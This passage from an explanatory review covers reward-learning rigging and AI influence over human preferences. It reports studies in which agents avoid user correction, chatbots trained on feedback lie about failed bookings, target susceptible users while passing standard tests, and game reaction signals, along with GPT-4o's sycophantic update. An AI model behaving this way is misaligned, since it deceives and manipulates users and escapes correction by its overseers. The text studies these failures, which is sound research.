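If the learning process is riggable, an agent may even choose an action that is worse under every objective it might learn. Suppose the mother would still answer "banker" and the father "doctor", but asking the mother now lowers the agent's score by one point whichever career is right.

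| | Banker reward | Doctor reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better in both columns. But if the child asks him, the doctor reward applies and the child gets 1. If the child asks the mother, the banker reward applies and the child gets 9, so the child asks her.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice when it follows its best policy. They also prove that every riggable process would lead to such a sacrifice under some relabelling, which replaces the candidate reward functions but keeps the learning rule. A riggable agent may still behave sensibly, but only because its candidate rewards happen not to make the sacrifice worthwhile.

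### What would have been in the envelope

The proposed remedy is to base the objective on what people would have said if the agent had not interfered. Suppose the designers tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function somebody put in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change what that person wrote. If they instead tell it to maximise whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, it can write the note itself. If they tell it to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on, it can still write a note, but that note is not evidence of what someone else would have written.

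This works for any learning process. The designers choose a default policy, π₀, and define the right reward function in each environment by what the original process would have concluded under that policy:

P(R | η, μ) = Σₕ P(*h* | π₀, μ) P(R | *h*, ρ)

The agent's actual policy doesn't appear in the formula, so the result is uninfluenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a 4×3 grid. The father is one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother two squares east, with money one square north and a stethoscope one square south. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. An agent that has asked neither parent gives the two careers equal weight. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer defines the right career.

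| The agent's prior | What the standard agent learns to do | Its own estimate of its reward | Its reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
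| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent makes a pointless trip to hear an answer it already knows, because its objective doesn't change until it has asked. In the second, it avoids asking because, as long as nobody tells it to be a doctor, half of its objective rewards taking the money. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer, and goes wrong whenever the mother would have disagreed.

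The comparison favours the counterfactual agent, because the researchers scored both agents by a rule that only it was built to follow. If they had treated the father as the authority, the result in the third row would have been different. The second row is the most convincing, because the standard agent ignores an answer that both parents would have given.

### What the remedy costs

A note in an envelope can stay the same whatever the agent does, but a person reacts to the agent. For example, a traveller rates a flight after the assistant has chosen and described it. After a year, the assistant has no direct evidence of what the traveller would have wanted without it, so it has to rely on a model of how the traveller would have lived in its absence.

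Armstrong and colleagues conclude that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it "will almost certainly be riggable". To avoid this, designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. They suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and change.

The approach behind the off-switch game avoids rigging in another way, by treating the person's true reward function as a fixed unknown and everything the person does as evidence about it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the agent never observes the true reward, so it can't learn from data how behaviour relates to that reward, and the designer has to specify the relationship. If the designer assumes Boltzmann choice, the agent may misread choices it has distorted. Other wrong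 assumptions may lead it to dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The approach also assumes a fixed reward function, which the traveller doesn't have if the assistant can change their preferences.

The counterfactual remedy avoids specifying that relationship, but it can also make the assistant ignore sincere requests. Suppose the assistant books a fast flight, which the traveller would never have tried otherwise. The traveller discovers how much they enjoy the extra afternoon at home and asks for more fast flights. To avoid influencing the traveller's preferences, an assistant that follows the counterfactual objective will keep acting on the old preference and book cheap flights.

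Neither approach removes the agent's incentive to gather information, and the gathering could itself be harmful. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user about their preferences.

Another solution is for the agent to judge its plans by its current objective, so that it gains nothing by changing the objective later. The paper tests this on an agent that should collect diamonds but starts with a reward for rocks. The user will correct the mistake if the agent passes by. An ordinary reward maximiser changes the settings so that rocks and diamonds both count, then collects both. If an agent uses its current objective and foresees the correction, it avoids the user and collects rocks. Only an agent that plans as though its objective will never change, even though it may, lets the user correct it and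 collects diamonds.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) proposes something similar for human values. The system judges possible futures by the values people have now, so it can't raise its score by making people easier to please. Because those values will evolve, it also relearns them periodically, whether or not doing so serves its current objective. Judging by current values removes the reward for changing people, but the system may still change them by accident, and it would then adopt their changed values at the next update.

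### Language models trained on users' reactions

Training a chatbot on users' reactions creates the conditions for rigging, because the chatbot's replies affect the reactions that define its reward. But much of the behaviour that earns approval is only sycophancy, in which a model flatters users or agrees with them when it shouldn't. Evidence of steering must show that the model changes what people want or choose, and that it does so because training rewarded the change.

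The clearest demonstration is from 2024 and involves no real users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval from users simulated by other language models. The results differed between tasks:

- In conversations like therapy, users already wanted to do something harmful and liked being encouraged. The model learned to encourage them. It also learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme. Both are severe forms of flattery.
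- In another task, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who did it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. This is steering of choices, although the researchers call the set-up unrealistic.
- In a booking task, the booking tool always failed, and users disliked hearing about errors. The model learned to lie that it had made the booking or to talk users out of the trip.

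Talking someone out of a trip is the closest of these examples to rigging, because the assistant can satisfy a user who wants the flight only by getting them to stop wanting it. When Williams and colleagues used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying but learned to discourage users more subtly.

They also ran the therapy task with only 2% of users susceptible. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. Adding safety data to the training did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when that data made up 75% of the total.

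The evidence from real users is milder. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot to attract the heart emoji that users can add to a reply. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the most heavily trained version received 28% more hearts, a rise from about 0.10% of replies to 0.13%. That version's helpfulness score fell by 16%.

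Users often leave a heart when they finish a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot learned to exploit this signal by cutting conversations short. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it sometimes said goodbye at every turn to users who hadn't finished. The test shows gaming and a more cheerful tone, but Han and colleagues counted only reactions, so it can't show whether users' preferences changed.

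### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released a noticeably more sycophantic version of GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company had earlier said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its forum.

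The tests before release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI sided with the users. Their reactions were reasonable evidence of what pleased people, but couldn't reliably show whether pleasing them was a good idea.

This case shows flattery on a large scale. Urging people to act on impulse could change what they do, but OpenAI reports no measurements of users' later choices or preferences. It also doesn't separate the effect of the new reward from the effects of the other changes.

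People also may not simply reward flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human comparisons between replies. In the collection with the largest effect, people preferred the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. In another, the difference was only 1.5 percentage points. The difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for example because the user was right.

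Automated judges can also push a model towards inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness, and the criteria for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. They picked 20 values likely to cause this problem. Training a small model to favour these values produced inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of replies, compared with 36.9% after training on their opposites. The training didn't use users' reactions, so the extra agreement can't have come from learning to influence users.

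### Memory and personalisation

An assistant can become more sycophantic without further training if it keeps a memory of the user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 students. They then asked several models for advice on personal conflicts in which an online community had judged the person asking in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest any wrongdoing.

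Adding a short profile distilled from a student's conversations raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Adding the full conversations instead raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points, respectively. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either.

Information lost in a summary may explain part of this. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) gave models simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked a related question. On moral questions that GPT-5.2 had answered correctly without any history, it switched to the user's mistaken answer 5.7% of the time when given the full conversation. With Mem0, a memory system that stores short extracts, it switched 41.2% of the time. On science questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to 3.5%.

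The extracts tended to keep the user's belief and drop the assistant's objections to it. Sycophancy with Mem0 was 6.9% when the user had admitted the mistake and 42.1% when the user had held firm against similar criticism. These systems responded to the retraction, as an updating system should.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller effect across 14 models. Placing a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. Agreement rose in every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the question, not just to extra text.

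All three studies show flattery or mirroring, not steering. The researchers fixed the users' histories and questions in advance and ended the experiments before the user replied, so nothing a model said could change what a user believed next. In ordinary use, an assistant could store a user's tentative opinion, agree with it, make the user more confident and then store the stronger version. This loop would change the evidence the assistant learns from, even if its training had never rewarded the change.

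### Changes in the people themselves

Other studies follow the users. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that people who had shared their emotions with an AI system were more likely to choose AI over a human the next time. They chose right after the conversation, so the effect may not have lasted. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found the effect named in its title in a three-week study with 12 sessions.

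In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. The chatbot remembered earlier sessions for some people, had a survey-based profile of others, and had no personal information about the rest. All three groups felt closer to the chatbot over time and found it more useful, and personalisation made no significant difference to either trend. People with the memory-based or non-personalised chatbot became less comfortable asking other people for advice, but those with the survey-based one did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts.

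These are changes in what people want, or at least say they want, so they are closer to influence than anything in the memory experiments. But the researchers had not trained the chatbots to produce these changes. The five-day study also had no group without a chatbot, so people's answers might have changed anyway.

Unlike these studies, the live test by Han and colleagues used chatbots that differed in how strongly training had rewarded users' reactions. If the researchers had also asked each version's users, before the test and a month later, what they wanted from a chatbot and from other people, differences between the groups could have shown whether training for approval changes preferences.

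## Which of a person's successive preferences should count

Even if an experiment like that showed that an assistant had changed what people want, it would not settle whether the assistant should now serve the new preferences or the old ones. The question also arises when nobody caused the change. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food. If the assistant can rule out a slip, a passing hunger and new information, and knows that Alice really does care less about her health than she used to, it still has to decide whether to follow her earlier instructions or her new ones.

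### One person with several reward functions

Carroll and colleagues analyse such cases with a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function. The dynamic version adds the person's cognitive state, θ, meaning anything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can change both θ and the outside world.

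Any of these reward functions can score any step, including steps when the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, Alice at her most determined has a view about the fast food she will want next month. A policy that is best under every reward function the person could come to have is a natural choice. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous when no such policy exists.

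In their main example, a system can at each step either push conspiracy theories at Bob, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his usual self. By his original preferences, a push is worth −100 and being left alone 10. By his altered preferences, a push is worth 100 and being left alone −100. The table gives the totals for three steps.

| Policy | By Bob's original preferences | By his altered preferences | By those he has at each step |
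|---|---|---|---|
| Never push | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Push every time | −300 | 300 | 100 |

The two versions of Bob rank the policies in opposite orders, so the problem is normatively ambiguous. The last column is the sum of the rewards at each moment, much as a recommender system might total clicks over time when learning to maximize them. The first push gives a reward of −100, because Bob is still his original self at that point, and the other two give 100 each.

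Over a horizon of H steps (the period for which the system adds up reward), pushing every time earns 100(H − 2) and never pushing earns 10H. With two steps, pushing earns 0 and not pushing earns 20, so the system leaves Bob alone. With three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and with ten they are 800 and 100. A system that maximises this total will therefore alter Bob over any horizon longer than two steps, even though he objected at the start.

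Perhaps −100 understates the objection. If Bob dreads years as a conspiracy theorist, he could report −1,000 for the first push, so that pushing him would not be worthwhile over the longer horizons either. But his altered self could then report 1,000 for each later push, and the original Bob could respond with an even lower number. Carroll and colleagues see no natural point at which this would stop. The sum also assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs, which philosophers and economists dispute.

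Adding up momentary rewards can even favor an action that the person opposes both before and after their preferences change. Suppose a person originally rates being left alone 5 and an intervention 0, but rates them 25 and 20 once the intervention has changed their preferences. Over three steps, leaving the person alone earns 15, but intervening twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system intervenes because the altered person rates both options higher.

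### Why describing the person's mind is not enough

Adding Bob's cognitive state to the model's description of the situation might seem enough to resolve the conflict. A single reward function could then give −100 to pushing Bob when he is his ordinary self and 100 to pushing him when he is a conspiracy theorist.

But that function scores each step by Bob's cognitive state at the time, which is the moment-by-moment objective again. It therefore can't represent his wish that the system never show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to enjoy them. The enlarged model lets designers score some steps by a cognitive state that Bob isn't in, but it doesn't determine which state they should use. As with the theorem that turns changing rewards into a fixed reward, someone has to supply the scoring rule first.

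The reward numbers alone don't determine which preferences should count either. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer that can nudge her to exercise. When tired, Diana assigns a nudge a reward of −100. Once she has energy, she assigns it 100, even for times when she will be tired. Her rewards and transitions are identical to Bob's, yet many people would side with the original Bob and the energised Diana. Any rule based only on rewards and transitions must treat the two cases alike, so it will get one of them wrong by those people's standards. Others may think that tired Diana is entitled to stay on the couch.

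### Keeping the preferences a person started with

If the system evaluates every step by Bob's original preferences, it gains nothing by giving him new ones. This protects him if he starts out as his usual self. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy by that standard is to keep pushing him toward conspiracy theories. If he recovers by chance, the system will push him back, whatever he now wants. Relearning his preferences every few months may not end this lock-in, because the locked-in Bob will ask for more of the same.

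Serving a person's initial preferences can also mean preventing those preferences from changing. Carroll and colleagues discuss a cooking game in which a player initially cares only about delivering finished soups, but enjoys each task more with practice. After delivering one onion, the player would care about onions and soups equally. A robot that serves the player's initial preferences therefore has a reason to stop the player from delivering that first onion, even when doing so would raise the score. Similarly, a therapy chatbot with a model of its user's initial preferences could keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the user would otherwise have begun to question.

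Serving a person's initial preferences doesn't guarantee that those preferences will last. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it would make him happy, but he isn't doing anything about it. His assistant could motivate him to write, but he would then find that he hates the life and want to stop. By his initial preferences, the best policy is still to get him writing and keep him at it. An assistant that follows this policy scores −10 at every step by his later preferences. His preferences change as a side effect of the assistant giving him what he initially wanted, not because it aims to change them.

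Carroll and colleagues count this as influence because they compare how a person's preferences develop under the system with how they would have developed if it had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy changes how the person's preferences develop relative to that baseline, even if the system gains nothing from the change itself.

### Eight objectives compared

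They then compare eight objectives, which differ in whose evaluation counts and in what the system may do. All except the last can be written as a total over the steps.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Reason for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step, judged by the preferences held at that step | The person living through a moment should judge it | Alters Bob, because his altered self gives higher scores |
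| Final reward | Every step, judged by the preferences held at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores every earlier objection and alters Bob even with a horizon of one |
| Initial reward | Every step, judged by the preferences held at the start | Changing preferences earns nothing | Causes lock-in, and makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts | Each step, judged by the preferences the person would probably have had by then without the system | Allows people to develop | Can't help people improve on that course, and still makes Derek a poet |
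| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave preferences to develop as they would have anyway | Rules out influence | Rules out good influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The next step alone, judged by present preferences | The system has no future to plan for | Uses clickbait, makes Derek a poet, and is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Every step, judged by one chosen set of preferences | Some preferences may be the right ones, such as fully informed ones | Somebody must choose them, and serving them can still change the person |
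| ParetoUD | No single total: a policy that every possible version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction, and that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another | No version is worse off because the system exists | Often permits only inaction |

Maximizing final reward has an odd result in Derek's case. When there is more than one step, the best policy is to push him into poetry until the last step and then leave him alone. Presumably his ambition returns during the pause, so he admires poets when his preferences are used to judge the outcome.

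Under simplifying assumptions, existing methods resemble some of these objectives. Inverse reinforcement learning is close to initial reward if giving demonstrations doesn't change the demonstrator. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished replies resembles final reward if each word counts as a step, because people rate a reply after it has affected them. If each reply counts as one step, the same training looks myopic. In practice, the ratings come from many people in many states of mind, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that such an arbitrary mixture would strike the right balance.

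### How far ahead the system looks

Shortening the planning horizon prevents some influence. A system that plans over fewer than ten steps can't discover a form of manipulation that takes ten. Influence also tends to lower reward at first, as it did with Bob, and a short horizon may not leave time to make up the loss. Carroll and colleagues prove that this protection is limited in a simple class of problems, with two reward functions, no randomness and no way to reverse the change in the person. In these problems, a system that maximises real-time reward will choose influence once its horizon is long enough, provided that the altered person's long-run average reward can exceed the best average available without influence.

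But a short horizon also leaves out the later harms of influence. Clickbait gets a click now but leaves the reader disillusioned with the recommendations, so a recommender optimized only for the next click will choose it. A longer horizon discourages clickbait by taking that disillusionment into account, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons. But it might also enable other strategies, such as making the service addictive.

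In one of the paper's numerical examples, leaving a person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing them gives −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence is the better policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Its total reward is 10 over 6 steps, compared with 6 for leaving the person alone, and 15 over 16 steps, compared with 16. A designer whose system plans 10 steps ahead could remove the incentive to influence by shortening the horizon to below 6 steps or extending it beyond 15, but extending it from 3 steps to 10 would create the incentive.

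A designer may also be wrong about how far ahead a system plans. Under mild assumptions, a recommender that seems to plan only one step, because it picks one video at a time, will converge on the policy that a long-horizon learner would have found. This happens if it always picks the video with the highest predicted viewing time for the whole session and the company keeps retraining the predictions on the resulting sessions.

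### When every version of the person must approve

ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") avoids choosing between the versions of a person by requiring all of them to agree. For every reachable cognitive state θ, a policy's expected total reward under R_θ must be at least as high as that of doing nothing.

This sometimes lets the system help. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. A future Taylor who became a cook would prefer cooking, and one who became a teacher would prefer teaching, but both would agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career.

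In Bob's case, the rule permits only inaction. By his original preferences, every push turns a gain of 10 into a loss of 100, so any policy that includes a push does worse than inaction. In general, if any version of a person thinks inaction is the best policy, that version can veto everything else. Tired Diana's veto, for example, keeps her on the couch. The more ways a system can change someone, the more versions of that person have a veto, including versions that only the system could bring about.

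The vetoes also apply only to action, not to inaction. Altered Bob gives three steps of inaction −300, but inaction can't fail the test because it is the standard of comparison. This matters when doing nothing favours one side. For Alice, doing nothing presumably means no fast food, so the rule enforces her earlier request without anyone having argued that it deserves priority. For some systems, it isn't clear what would count as doing nothing. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

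They conclude that designers face a trade-off between building a cautious system that may do very little and deciding which influence on people's preferences is acceptable. Measuring preferences better wouldn't remove this trade-off, because the analysis already assumes that the system knows all the reward functions and how they change.

### What four philosophers would tell the assistant

Philosophers have worked on this problem for decades, mostly for people choosing for themselves. One case shows how their views differ. Suppose the traveller took cheap flights for ten years to save for a year of living abroad, and told the assistant to protect the fund, even from the traveller's own later requests. The traveller's employer then ruled out long leave. Some months later, the traveller says living abroad never had much appeal and asks the assistant to spend the fund on fast flights. The assistant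 has just learned that the employer will allow long leave after all.

Derek the poet comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, which asks whether desires that a person no longer has still give them reasons to act. The background is what Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, calls the Self-interest Theory, on which people have most reason to do whatever would be best for themselves and should give equal weight to all parts of their future. Parfit objects that the theory treats the difference between two people as supremely important but the difference between one person's youth and old age as unimportant, a combination he finds hard to defend.

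Hardly anyone thinks that a person who has lost all interest in poetry should write poems because they once longed to, even if they wanted to write them whether or not the longing lasted. Yet if what people will want at sixty gives them a reason to act now, what they wanted at twenty apparently should too. One way to avoid this conflict is the present-aim theory, which bases a person's reasons on what they want now.

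An assistant that followed the present-aim theory would spend the fund. One that counted the traveller's past, present and future wants equally would weigh ten years of wanting to go abroad against a few months of not wanting to, and would probably refuse to spend it. Someone who thinks the assistant should count future wants but ignore past ones has to explain why.

Jon Elster would look at how the new preference arose. In *Sour Grapes*, he asks why the satisfaction of wants should be the test of a just choice when people adjust their wants to what they can get. The fox in the fable decides that the grapes are sour because he believes he can't have them. If satisfaction is all that matters, keeping him away from the grapes does him no harm. Elster treats this adjustment as a blind process that happens without the fox's awareness, unlike a Buddhist's deliberate effort to give up a desire.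 If wants adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them, so a theory that aims to satisfy wants could not recommend one policy over another. A satisfaction score would have the same defect if it were used to evaluate an assistant whose users come to like whatever it gives them.

The traveller lost interest in living abroad just after it became impossible, as we would expect of an adapted preference. On Elster's account, the assistant should mention the new leave policy before doing anything with the fund. If the traveller still wants fast flights after learning of the policy, sour grapes becomes a less likely explanation, though a preference might outlast the obstacle that produced it.

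According to Carroll and colleagues' summary of work on transformative experience, L. A. Paul argues that people have no rational basis for decisions that change the self. Someone who has never lived abroad can't know what it would be like, and a year there may change the values they would judge it by. A forecast that the traveller would be glad to have gone is therefore a poor reason to go, because a year spent another way might have produced a different person who was equally glad of that choice. Paul suggests that people facing such choices ask whether they want to discover who they would become. The assistant could ask the traveller this question, but it should not claim to have worked out the answer.

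Richard Pettigrew is more optimistic. Carroll and colleagues attribute to him the view that people can choose rationally for their changing selves by taking a weighted average of what their different selves value. Suppose the traveller's selves score the options as follows, where "future self" means the self that each option would produce.

| Option | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
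| A year abroad | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Fast flights | 2 | 6 | 6 |

The method expresses the disagreement in numbers, but the answer depends on the weights. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the year abroad scores 5.9 and the flights 5.2, so the assistant should keep the fund. If the past self gets no weight and the others get 0.6 and 0.4, the year abroad scores 5.0 and the flights 6.0, so the assistant should spend the money on the flights.

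Carroll and colleagues consider this a significant step forward but have two reservations. If people reassess the weights at every decision, their plans may be inconsistent over time. For example, the assistant could book the year abroad in January and cancel it in March. The weights may also be impossible to separate from the scores, because when the original Bob gives a push a score of −100, he has probably already considered how much a contented conspiracy theorist's opinion should count.

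Paul and Pettigrew also disagree about nudges, which matter more for an assistant that might try to change the traveller's mind. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as they themselves judge afterwards. Bob's conversion would pass that test. Pettigrew replies that the nudge may have produced the favourable judgement, and requires people to approve of it both before and after. ParetoUD extends this condition to long sequences of actions, which is why it is so restrictive. By Pettigrew's test, the assistant should not press the traveller to go abroad, because the traveller would object beforehand.

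These philosophers disagree about what to do with the money, but none of their arguments gives the assistant a reason to keep quiet about the leave. The case is harder if the traveller has heard the news, thought about it, and still asks for the flights.

### Norms for the role of an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is a mistake to look for the right set of preferences to serve. They argue that when a person's preferences change through drift, an act of will or a transformation, the preferences alone can't determine which set should count, because neither is better informed. Averaging over the person's successive selves also overlooks the practical unity that makes those selves one person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role, which for a general-purpose assistant means the ideal of a good assistant.

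On their account, a good assistant doesn't claim certainty about what people want or assume that preferences in one context carry over to another. It recognises that some options may be impossible to rank, and in those cases it helps the person make an informed choice and stays neutral about the result. It treats people's values as potentially more important than their immediate requests, and lets those values change without manipulating or restricting them. It may also refuse to help someone harm others.

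They argue that developers already do something like this under another name. People who rate chatbot replies during training usually apply a standard, such as whether a reply is helpful, truthful or harmless, and seldom report what they themselves would like as users.

Role-based standards would not by themselves remove an assistant's incentive to steer its users. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if a system's reward depends on the current context and the system adds up reward across contexts, it gains by persuading users to give it easier instructions, which is close to rigging. They suggest a system that ranks outcomes only within a given sequence of contexts and has no preference between sequences. Such an assistant would serve both price-minded and time-minded travellers well and would have no reason to turn one into the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is unclear how to engineer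 such a system at scale.

Under the ideal, the assistant should tell the traveller about the leave, explain what spending the money would rule out, and not campaign for either option. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle what the assistant should do if the traveller still asks for the flights. Respect for the traveller's autonomy favours doing as they ask. But if values can take priority over requests, the assistant has a reason to refuse, because ten years of saving is fairly good evidence of a value and the traveller did ask it to protect the fund.

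Someone must still decide which changes of mind an assistant should accept. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want it to let values change in "normatively acceptable" ways, but they acknowledge that this phrase assumes an answer to the question. They hold that the people affected should negotiate and agree on the standards. That seems better than leaving the choice to whoever writes the objective. It also makes the task smaller, since a travel assistant and a therapy chatbot can have different rules and neither needs a theory of the good life. But earlier systems may have shaped the preferences of the people negotiating, so the procedure doesn't fully solve the problem. The parties could also agree on standards too vague to decide cases like the traveller's.

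### Governing how preferences develop

*Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, starts from the premise that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so the task is to govern that influence. They describe preferences as having four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. All four change over time, and people form them partly through interaction, including with the systems trying to learn them.

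Their model tracks the world, the person's preferences and the person's beliefs. It separates the system's actions from the way it presents options and asks questions, which designers control. The system can't observe the person's well-being directly, so it forms an estimate and tries to make well-being as high as it can by that estimate, over the whole course of events and subject to five constraints:

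- **Inner coherence:** the total conflict between the person's layers of preference stays below a limit.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person's dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by the preferences they have at the end, stays below a limit.
- **Bounded influence:** the person's preferences stay within set distances of where they would have been under a baseline policy.
- **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors in the beliefs behind the person's preferences don't increase on average.
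- **Empowerment:** the less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it favours keeping their options open.

These constraints would catch some cases that the simpler objectives miss. Bob's conversion passes reflective endorsement because the altered Bob is delighted with it, but it fails epistemic integrity if the theories he comes to believe are false. If a system instead made him obsessed with a harmless hobby, he might not acquire any false beliefs, and bounded influence would have to be the main safeguard.

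That constraint limits the sum, over all time steps, of the distance between the person's expected preferences under the system and under the baseline, so a single lasting change counts again at every step. Suppose an assistant books the traveller a direct flight, the traveller discovers how much they dislike layovers, and their weight on speed rises permanently by 0.1. With monthly steps, this uses 1.2 units of the influence budget in a year and 12 in ten years. Any fixed budget would eventually run out, even though the assistant changed the traveller's preferences only once and for a reason the traveller is glad of. Kanwal and Tran intend a second limit to cap the speed of change, but as written it applies to the same distance, so it restricts how far the person's preferences have moved from the baseline, however slowly they moved.

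Choosing the baseline also requires judgement. Kanwal and Tran suggest that minimal intervention may suit some settings, but that an AI tutor may be better compared with a human tutor. They think a system may need to intervene to protect a person's agency when that person's existing course involves addiction or violence, and a rule that measures every departure from that course would count the intervention against the system. They reject ParetoUD because it would so often recommend inaction. Their own constraints allow more intervention, but only because designers set the limits, choose the baseline and define factual error.

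They acknowledge that once a model includes changes in preference, the right behaviour remains undetermined until someone commits to a view of "which changes should count as improvements". They claim that the framework has the advantage of letting other people examine these commitments. A critic could ask why an assistant's designers allowed a shift of 0.1 and not 0.3, but would find it much harder to ask such a question about a reward learned from millions of ratings. They also propose that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so they would require far less of a tool that someone uses once than of an assistant that has managed a traveller's plans and savings for ten years.
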